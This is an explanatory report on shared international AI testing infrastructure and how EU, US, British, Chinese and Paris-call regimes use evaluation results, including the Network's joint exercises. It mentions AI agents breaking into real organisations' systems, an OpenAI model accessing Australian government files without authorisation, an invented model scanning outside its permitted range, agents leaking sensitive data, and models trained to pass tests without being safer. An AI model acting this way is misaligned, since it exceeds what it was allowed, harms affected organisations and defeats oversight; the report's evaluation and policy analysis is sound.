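# Shared infrastructure for international AI safety testing and its place beside national and supranational regulation

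## What shared testing infrastructure is

Shared testing infrastructure consists of the methods, software, test sets, secure sites, equipment and reporting channels that several states use to examine AI models. States need it because companies train models in one country, most often the United States, for use in many others, and few of those other countries' governments employ anyone who could test them. Each government also writes its own rules. The testing bodies that do exist are small. The American one receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story from autumn 2026.

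### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Graduate-level science questions test what it can do. Measuring how often it deceives users tests what it tends to do. Red-teaming, which means attacking its safeguards to get a forbidden answer, tests what it can be made to do. In the simplest automated evaluation, the evaluator sends the model a fixed list of questions, a program or a second model grades the answers, and the evaluator reports the percentage correct. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to the public.

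*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the NAAIMES group of government testing bodies, warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they prompt it badly. An official who sees only a low score therefore cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test was poorly run.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so which models qualify changes as models improve. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from a Washington think tank, listed the lack of an agreed meaning of "frontier" among the obstacles to common testing. The European Union's AI Act instead sets a fixed threshold, giving developers extra duties once training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

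Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. A tester who sends questions to a model over the internet has no access to the weights, which suits the developer but limits what the tester can examine.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI. CSIS describes the functions of these institutes as research, testing, and guidance for industry and the public. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It is a unit of the Commerce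 Department and has a role in the administration's scheme for testing frontier models before deployment, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* explains. Both the British and American bodies have depended largely on developers' cooperation. The EU's equivalent, the AI Office, is also a regulator.

### The five parts

Methods and standards come first, because two governments that test differently cannot compare their results. NAAIMES's guide, for example, takes an evaluator through choosing a test, writing down the procedure, running it and looking for errors. It covers only automated tests that somebody else has already built, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of what a model tends to do, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and most of the problems specific to testing agents (models that use tools and act over many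 steps). These omissions include much of what worries governments most. NAAIMES's members intend to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The second part is software and test sets. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, are programs for running evaluations, and both include many public tests. Public tests are easy to share but become less reliable over time, since a model trained on the questions will score too well. Governments therefore also want tests that no developer has seen. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and its makers keep the data private. FedScoop reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and that they usually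 answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

The third part is access and secure test sites. A developer may give testers access to the public product, an unreleased version, a version without safeguards, or the weights. AISI, for example, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. A secure site is a place or computer system where testers can run a model without leaking the developer's secrets or letting the model reach outside systems. Keeping models away from outside systems became urgent in 2026, when models under test broke into the systems of real organisations.

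The fourth part is verification equipment, which is used for agreements between states that do not trust each other. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. One example of such equipment is a chip that can issue an attestation, a cryptographic statement about which program it is running. An inspector could use the attestation to check that a machine runs the version of a model that testers examined. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which governments and companies signed on 9 November, lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, but its detailed commitments describe no equipment for it.

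The last part is a set of channels for sharing results and warnings. In Paris, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They also committed to early warning of serious incidents. They were less definite about who would run such a system, recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

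### Four kinds of rule

A test result has no legal effect of its own. What follows from it depends on the rule that applies.

National regulation binds the firms within one state's jurisdiction, and a new government can change it quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to disclose the results of safety tests (TIME, 2024), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By October 2026, Trump's AI task force was telling developers that they must report security incidents. A state can also test models without placing a legal duty on developers. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to recent breaches of companies by rogue agents.

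Supranational regulation in this field means EU law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. It binds firms directly, including foreign firms that put their models on the EU market. Developers may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code calls for evaluations with internal validity (the score reflects the model, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else could repeat the evaluation).

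International agreements are made between states. A treaty binds the governments that join it, and usually affects companies only once each government has passed its own law. Memoranda and declarations normally create no legal obligation. The Paris Declaration is non-binding, although nine companies signed it alongside nine governments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Its limited reach is another weakness, as the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared.

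Voluntary commitments come from companies. Six companies, including Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety practices. A company that abandons such a commitment may damage its reputation but ordinarily breaks no law.

Testers use the shared infrastructure to produce evidence, and lawmakers, regulators and the parties to agreements decide what consequences to attach to it. If a shared test showed that a model could complete most of a set of realistic hacking tasks, the EU might require the developer to reduce the risk, a government with a voluntary scheme might ask the company to delay release, and states with a treaty might have agreed beforehand that nobody would deploy such a model. All three could use the same measurement. CSIS compares this to a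 common measuring stick, on which each country picks the level that suits its tolerance for risk, and points to car safety as a precedent. American crash tests rate cars out of five stars, and buyers and manufacturers act on the ratings. NAAIMES also limits itself to evidence, and its guide expressly leaves out how to interpret results.

In practice the line is less clear, because whoever chooses the tests also chooses which dangers are measured. NAAIMES itself warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy to score automatically rather than the ones they care about. A regulator that adopts a shared test also adopts those choices, so it needs some say in them.

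### From two institutes to the Network

Britain and the United States set up the first two AI safety institutes a day apart in November 2023, around the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes plans for a common approach to testing, at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and possible exchanges of staff. According to TIME, the common approach meant "using the same methods and underlying infrastructure", which makes the memorandum an early official promise of shared testing infrastructure. From the start, the two institutes were to share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed, so a contract with a developer can stop one institute from telling the other what it found.

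The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories aimed to speed up the science of AI safety, make the institutes' work compatible and perhaps develop evaluations together. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya became the final member. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not get their own seats, and China is not a member.

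In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented this as a new focus on the science of measurement and named Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety". The members' work has changed too. Apart from running some joint tests, they have since worked mainly on good practice for evaluators, starting with a short list of agreed principles in February 2026 and following it with the full guide in July. This narrower mandate suits a group whose governments disagree about regulation, because they can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on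 what to do about it. It also means the Network has not settled what level of risk is acceptable.

### Why states share, and why they hold back

The most obvious reason to share tests is cost. DualChem, a single test in one field, needed experts to write its 600 questions and reviewers with doctorates to check them. If ten institutes each build their own version, they pay ten times for much the same thing. For a state with no institute, shared tools may be the only affordable way to check a developer's claims.

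Comparability matters to companies as well as governments. CSIS gives the example of a firm that must prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which wastes effort and can become a barrier to trade. The third reason is that harm crosses borders. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Good testing of that model would have benefited Australia wherever it took place.

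That last point also explains why states may do too little. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the economic idea of a public good, something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can stop others from using. Each state is tempted to let others pay for such a good. Open test software fits this definition well. Unpublished test sets and early access to models are what economists call club goods, because their holders can exclude outsiders. A club can make its members contribute, but the drawback is that most countries, which use AI but do not build it, stay outside.

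The first reason to limit sharing is the need for secrecy. A detailed test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons contains hazardous knowledge, and attackers can use the same techniques as testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Blomquist and colleagues argue more generally that some safety work advances capabilities that states want to keep from rivals. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share among the questions the Network's members have not settled.

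The second is sovereignty. The United States treats the Network partly as an instrument of its own policy. NIST, which houses CAISSI, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that one aim of taking part was to "counter authoritarian influence". When the British prime minister proposed a single set of global principles for AI in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Other governments want more central authority. That month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

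The strongest evidence concerns Britain's dependence on the United States. Britain's AISI is the best-funded government testing body in the world, but the models it most needs to test are American. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It reversed the decision within weeks, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode showed that one government's request could put another's testing programme in doubt.

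A state depends on its partners more for some of the five parts than for others. If it has copied Inspect or adopted a written method, it can keep using it after a partner leaves. Access to unreleased models, another party's secure site and confidential warnings lasts only as long as the provider agrees, so a state that builds its regulation on those needs a fallback.

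## What each law or agreement needs from a test

An official planning shared infrastructure has to start from the legal question a test must help answer. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague for any of the regimes below. An EU official may need to know whether a developer has broken a duty under the AI Act. An American official may want to know whether a model's hacking ability passes a secret threshold. An auditor working under the White House accord has to find out whether a company's own monitoring works. The regimes also differ in who must produce the evidence, who receives it, whose test counts and what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.

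### The European Union

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. A firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The rules can still apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it offers to others.

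The heaviest duties concern models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. This effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

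The first test that counts in the EU is the developer's own. Signatories to the Code of Practice also undertake to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model, and to send the AI Office a report on its risks. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception gives governments a practical reason to train more evaluators, because a shortage can excuse developers from independent testing.

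A company that has not signed the Code must convince the Commission by other means that it complies. If it follows a harmonised European standard, it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the Commission starts by assuming that it complies. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A shared test method that became part of such a standard would gain legal weight in every member state at once.

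The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. If talks fail, the AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under *Article 92*, it can also evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

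Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A British or American test can prompt the AI Office to investigate, but the Commission's own staff or experts it has appointed must carry out the evaluation that supports the order.

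Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that a developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld information or gave false information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model. A bad test result is therefore not an offence in itself. A developer that finds a dangerous ability, reports it and deals with it has done much of what the Act requires. Refusing access to the Commission's testers can lead to a fine even if the model is harmless.

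*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the access the European Commission may demand, including to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did, which helps to keep test questions secret. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experienced outside testers have often worked under such contracts, which do not automatically disqualify them, but a testing body that hopes to serve the Commission should record who paid it and for what.

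Evidence behind a fine must also withstand the developer's defence. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it may see the documents those findings mention, with secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the developer can normally read the full, unredacted file, except for the authorities' internal papers and, in exceptional cases, documents the Commission withholds. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents accepts that the Commission may grant this access. A foreign institute that lends the EU a secret test set should therefore recognise that the developer's outside experts may read it.

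The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and there are signs that the developer has infringed the Act. To support such a step, testers have to connect the danger they found to a duty that the developer seems to have neglected.

The Act leaves member states' national security powers untouched and excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The word "exclusively" suggests that a model on general sale stays within the Act even if an army also uses it. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The exclusion leaves a gap in any shared system, because a member state's intelligence service could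 test the same model for its own purposes and the Act would not oblige it to tell the AI Office what it found.

### The United States

No general federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model or show anyone the results. The federal government relies on a voluntary testing scheme and a voluntary accord, while a few states have passed binding laws.

The testing scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,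 and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence or approval.

In legal terms, the test addresses one narrow question about cyber capability, which only the government's own benchmark can settle. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and that the shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order, although it might lose some influence over who gets early access.

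The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more kinds of risk but needs a different kind of test. Its signatories promise four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The external assessment therefore mainly covers the company's controls, and a test of the model helps only if it shows whether those controls caught what they should have.

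Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so six auditors could check six companies in six different ways. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which gives developers of shared testing methods a chance to contribute. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

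The companies and the administration's AI task force set dates on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Reuters listed SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, whereas the September signatories had included xAI. The dates cover when a company should have an auditor, but not what the auditor must find or publish. The administration's thinking may change soon, because its new Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces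 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

State laws set stricter formal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an outside test. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. In all three states, the developer chooses much of what it measures because the law mostly holds it to its own published plan. Congress could still override the state laws.

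### Britain and China

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. British law does not oblige a developer to give AISI a model, and AISI cannot fine a company or block a release. The arrangement has let the institute see models before the public does, and it can report to ministers and to the developer without first proving that anyone broke a law. But a developer may withdraw, or another government may press it to, as the episode of September 2026 showed.

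China's system is closest to an examination with a pass mark. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment of public services that could sway public opinion or mobilise society. Providers of these services must also file their algorithms with the authorities, who can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the scoring in a technical document published in 2024. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

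Most of the risks on the Chinese list concern what a chatbot writes, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A hacking evaluation built for Washington or Brussels would cover few of these risks, and Western officials would learn almost nothing about hacking from the Chinese question bank, so the two sides can share methods of sampling and grading more easily than the tests themselves.

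### The Paris call

Signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration of 9 November 2026, promised to share findings and early warnings. They also committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to responsibility and accountability for everyone in the AI industry, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement. BetaKit reports that the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when a failure threatens to spread.

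Evaluations under the call should cover malicious use and loss of control (a model acting outside its operators' control), according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. The article also notes that the French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. Signatories therefore know which topics to test, but have not been told how often to test or how good a result must be.

A Haber lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories, the companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Other counts differ, and the text remains open to new signatures. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this text and the White House accord, so an evaluation of one of their models could serve both. Britain and Japan joined the meeting but are not on A Haber's list.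 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise and plans to raise AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who must show what, and to whom | Whose test counts | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers show the AI Office that they have evaluated the model and reduced systemic risks | The developer's, outside evaluators' under the Code, and the Commission's own | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
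| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers may let federal agencies measure a model's hacking ability | The government's classified benchmark | None | Voluntary; framework finalised August 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies show their own boards that their controls work | An auditor each company hires | None | Voluntary; auditor by 31 December 2026, board review by 31 January 2027 |
| US state laws | Large developers publish risk plans and assessments; Illinois adds audits | Mostly the developer's; the auditor's in Illinois | Up to $1 million per violation in California | California since 2026, New York from 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 |
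| United Kingdom | Developers may let AISI test a model | AISI's | None | Voluntary |
| China | Providers show regulators that a public service meets content and security rules | A security assessment against a set pass mark | Suspension of the service, among others | In force since August 2023 |
| Paris call | Companies allow independent tests; signatories share non-sensitive results | Independent evaluators' | None | Signed 9 November 2026; open to others |

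### One cyber evaluation in three jurisdictions

An invented case shows how much of a single report each jurisdiction could use. A testing institute examines an unreleased model in a simulated company network. It first tests a version without safeguards on 40 hacking tasks, running each task ten times, and the model completes 28 of them at least once. When the institute repeats the tests with safeguards on, the model completes six. In two of the 400 runs without safeguards, the model also scans computers outside the range the testers had told it to attack. The report gives these results, the exact version tested, the tools and prompts used, and the time allowed. The institute keeps the full logs.

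In the EU, the developer could put nearly all of this into its Article 55 file. The 28 completed tasks are evidence of a capability, the guarded runs are evidence about a safeguard, and the two scans are relevant to loss of control. If the institute is independent and qualified, the work could also count as the outside evaluation that the Code calls for. The report would not assess the risk itself. It shows that the model can break into a simulated network, but not how many people could use that ability, how much damage they could do across the EU, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria. It also leaves out every danger other than hacking.

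The Commission could cite the report when asking the developer for information, but it would need its own Article 92 evaluation before ordering the developer to reduce the risk. To impose a fine, it would also have to identify a breach and show at least negligence. The version tested and the method used would matter a great deal, because the developer's lawyers could argue that the institute had tested an early version that no customer ever used.

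American federal officials could use the 28 completed tasks as a reason to invite the developer into the testing scheme, but not to designate the model, because designation depends on the classified benchmark and this institute ran different tasks. If the institute took eight weeks, its report would arrive after a 30-day access period had ended. An auditor under the accord would first ask whether the company's own monitoring detected the two unauthorised scans. The report would show this only if the company had its monitoring on during the test and shared the records. In California, the developer would summarise the result and disclose the institute's role, and readers would need the developer's published framework to see whether the six tasks completed with safeguards on exceeded any limit the company had set.

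AISI could use the whole report immediately to press the developer for stronger safeguards, brief ministers and warn those who defend important networks. But Britain has no legal threshold and no power to act on one. If the developer released the model unchanged the next day, AISI could object, and its private objections may carry some weight, but it could not stop the release.

The easiest remedy is to plan for all three uses before the test begins. The institute in this example could have run the company's monitoring alongside its own, recorded its contracts with developers, and asked the developer to confirm later whether the released version matched the tested one. None of this requires more runs of the model. Each government could then add its own legal assessment in a separate annex. Whether one government should accept another's result at all depends on trust between the testers.

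### A test that answers no legal question

A scientifically sound test can still be useless to the official who commissioned it. Suppose an institute reports that a model scored 71% on a broad set of security questions, five points more than its predecessor. A regulator cannot tell from this score whether the developer neglected a duty, an auditor learns nothing from it about the company's controls, and the American threshold depends on a different test. The score is still worth measuring because it might help researchers follow progress. But if a shared programme produced only such scores, each government would have to start again when it had a decision to make.

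One safeguard is to write down before testing who will decide what, by which date, and which result would change the decision. If no result would change it, the official should either describe the test as research or choose another one. But laws usually lag behind the technology, so an institute that tested only for dangers already named in law would miss new ones. The AI Act makes some allowance for new dangers, since its scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk and so give it grounds to investigate. A sensible programme would keep part of its budget for open-ended work and say openly that this work supports no immediate legal step.

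### A law that treats a pass as proof of safety

A law should not treat passing a named test as proof that a model is safe or that its developer has met all its duties. Legislators who want certainty may write such a rule, and companies have a fair argument for something like it. They need to know in advance what will satisfy a regulator, and a developer that gains nothing from a good result has less reason to invite testers in.

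A test can show that a model has done something, but it can never prove that the model could not do it. Even a clean result from a well-run test leaves more doubt than it seems to. Suppose the invented model had made no unauthorised scans in 400 runs. If its true rate of such scans were 0.75%, or three in 400, testers would still see none in a set of 400 about one time in 20. At a million runs a month, that rate would mean 7,500 unauthorised scans. The calculation also assumes that users will treat the model as the testers did, but attackers will use it differently.

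Another problem with a fixed pass mark is that it reflects only what the examiners thought to ask. A chatbot could pass the Chinese content assessment and still be good at hacking. Developers can also train a model to pass without making it safer.

EU law avoids the worst of this problem. Its presumption of conformity covers only the duties that the standard addresses, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if the information was incomplete or the model's risks have changed significantly. The American order avoids the problem by giving no approval that a developer could present as proof, but this leaves companies less certain and reduces the government's control. A state writing new rules would probably do better to limit the effect of a passed test. The result would apply to one version of a model, only for the risks actually tested and for a set period, and it would lapse when the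 developer adds tools or someone finds a way round the safeguards.

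## Agreeing on methods so that two testers get the same result

A government can rely on another government's test result only if a second tester, using the same method, would get nearly the same number. This is hard to achieve because an evaluation involves many small choices, and two testers can differ on each one.

### How an automated evaluation runs

A tester who wants to measure how well a model can break into computers first picks a set of tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40 professional-level puzzles in which the model must find a secret inside a vulnerable system. Intercode has 79 puzzles, which models have found much easier. Two testers who both report "hacking ability" but use different sets will get very different scores, even if they do everything else the same way.

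Testers may be able to access the same open model through several companies, some of which store its weights at lower precision or accept only shorter inputs. Either can make the model perform worse, so NAAIMES wants evaluators to record the provider as well as the model's version.

Testers may also prompt the model differently. One may simply state the task, while another adds worked examples and tells the model to reason step by step. To test the model as an agent, the tester also gives it tools, such as a command line, and writes a program that runs the model's commands and returns the output. A missing or broken tool can make a capable model fail.

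Sampling settings control how the model chooses its words. The best known, temperature, sets how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, the output can vary, partly because the provider processes many requests together. The tester also limits the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and a low limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. Because results vary from run to run, a careful tester has the model attempt each task several times.

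The grader then marks the results. For a puzzle with one right answer, a program searches the model's text for that answer, and it may mark a correct response wrong if it looks in the wrong place. For an open question, a second model usually marks the answer against written criteria.

Finally, the tester combines all the marks into a summary statistic, and the choice of statistic alone can greatly change the result. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Network's July 2025 exercise, one model solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks on some but not all of its ten attempts. A tester who counted every task the model solved at least once would have given it a score 57 percentage points higher than one who counted only the tasks it solved every time.

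### The joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises, two of them in separate strands. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still counted only three in November 2026. Singapore and South Korea had published a further test of their own that June.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
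| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Prompts on five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French set of 13,000 prompts | UK |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
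| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | Cybench and Intercode | UK, EU and Australia |
| June 2026, data leaks | Three unnamed agents | 12 office and customer-service scenarios | Singapore and South Korea |

The scores are out of date because the Network tested models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have long since overtaken. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the July exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The evidence on why testers disagreed remains useful.

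In the pilot, all three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. But on the mathematics problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gaps to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

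Scores differed more on the reading test, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The American testers scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3 on a measure that balances wrong answers against missed ones. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. A regulator worried about skilled attackers needs the American score, because it is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, while the British score is closer to what someone would get by simply asking.

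All ten members contributed to the February 2025 exercise, translating more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. More usefully, it reports that the automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. These disagreements most often arose when the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

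Translation caused problems that graders could not fix. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless. Reviewers in different countries could therefore correctly give the same answer different marks.

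The members agreed on prompts and software for the cybersecurity strand before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time that the pilot teams had spent reconciling their results afterwards.

Every member except the United States took part in the July 2025 exercise on agents. In the strand on leaks and fraud, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the other in about 23%. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two grading models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

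In the cybersecurity strand, testers changed one setting at a time and most changes made little difference, which complicates the lesson of the pilot. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, although one model hit the lower limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. But the strand covered only two models and had limited statistical power, so it cannot rule out modest effects.

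Temperature affected one of the two models, but the published accounts disagree on which. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, while in the British summary it was Model F. Their full report is more likely to be right, because it gives the scores at each temperature and a possible reason Model F was unaffected (its other settings already limited how varied its output could be).

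These exercises provide less direct evidence on repeatability than their size suggests. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and several other members worked on translation, marking or analysis. Members learned a good deal about designing and interpreting a test together, but only a few produced independent scores to compare.

The test by Singapore and South Korea addresses repeatability more directly. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents routine jobs that involved sensitive data. In one job, an agent had to arrange a meeting with an outside firm and send out a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own company was thinking of suing that firm. The two institutes used the same scenarios, models, criteria and grading model, with ten runs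 of each scenario, but each built its own testing program.

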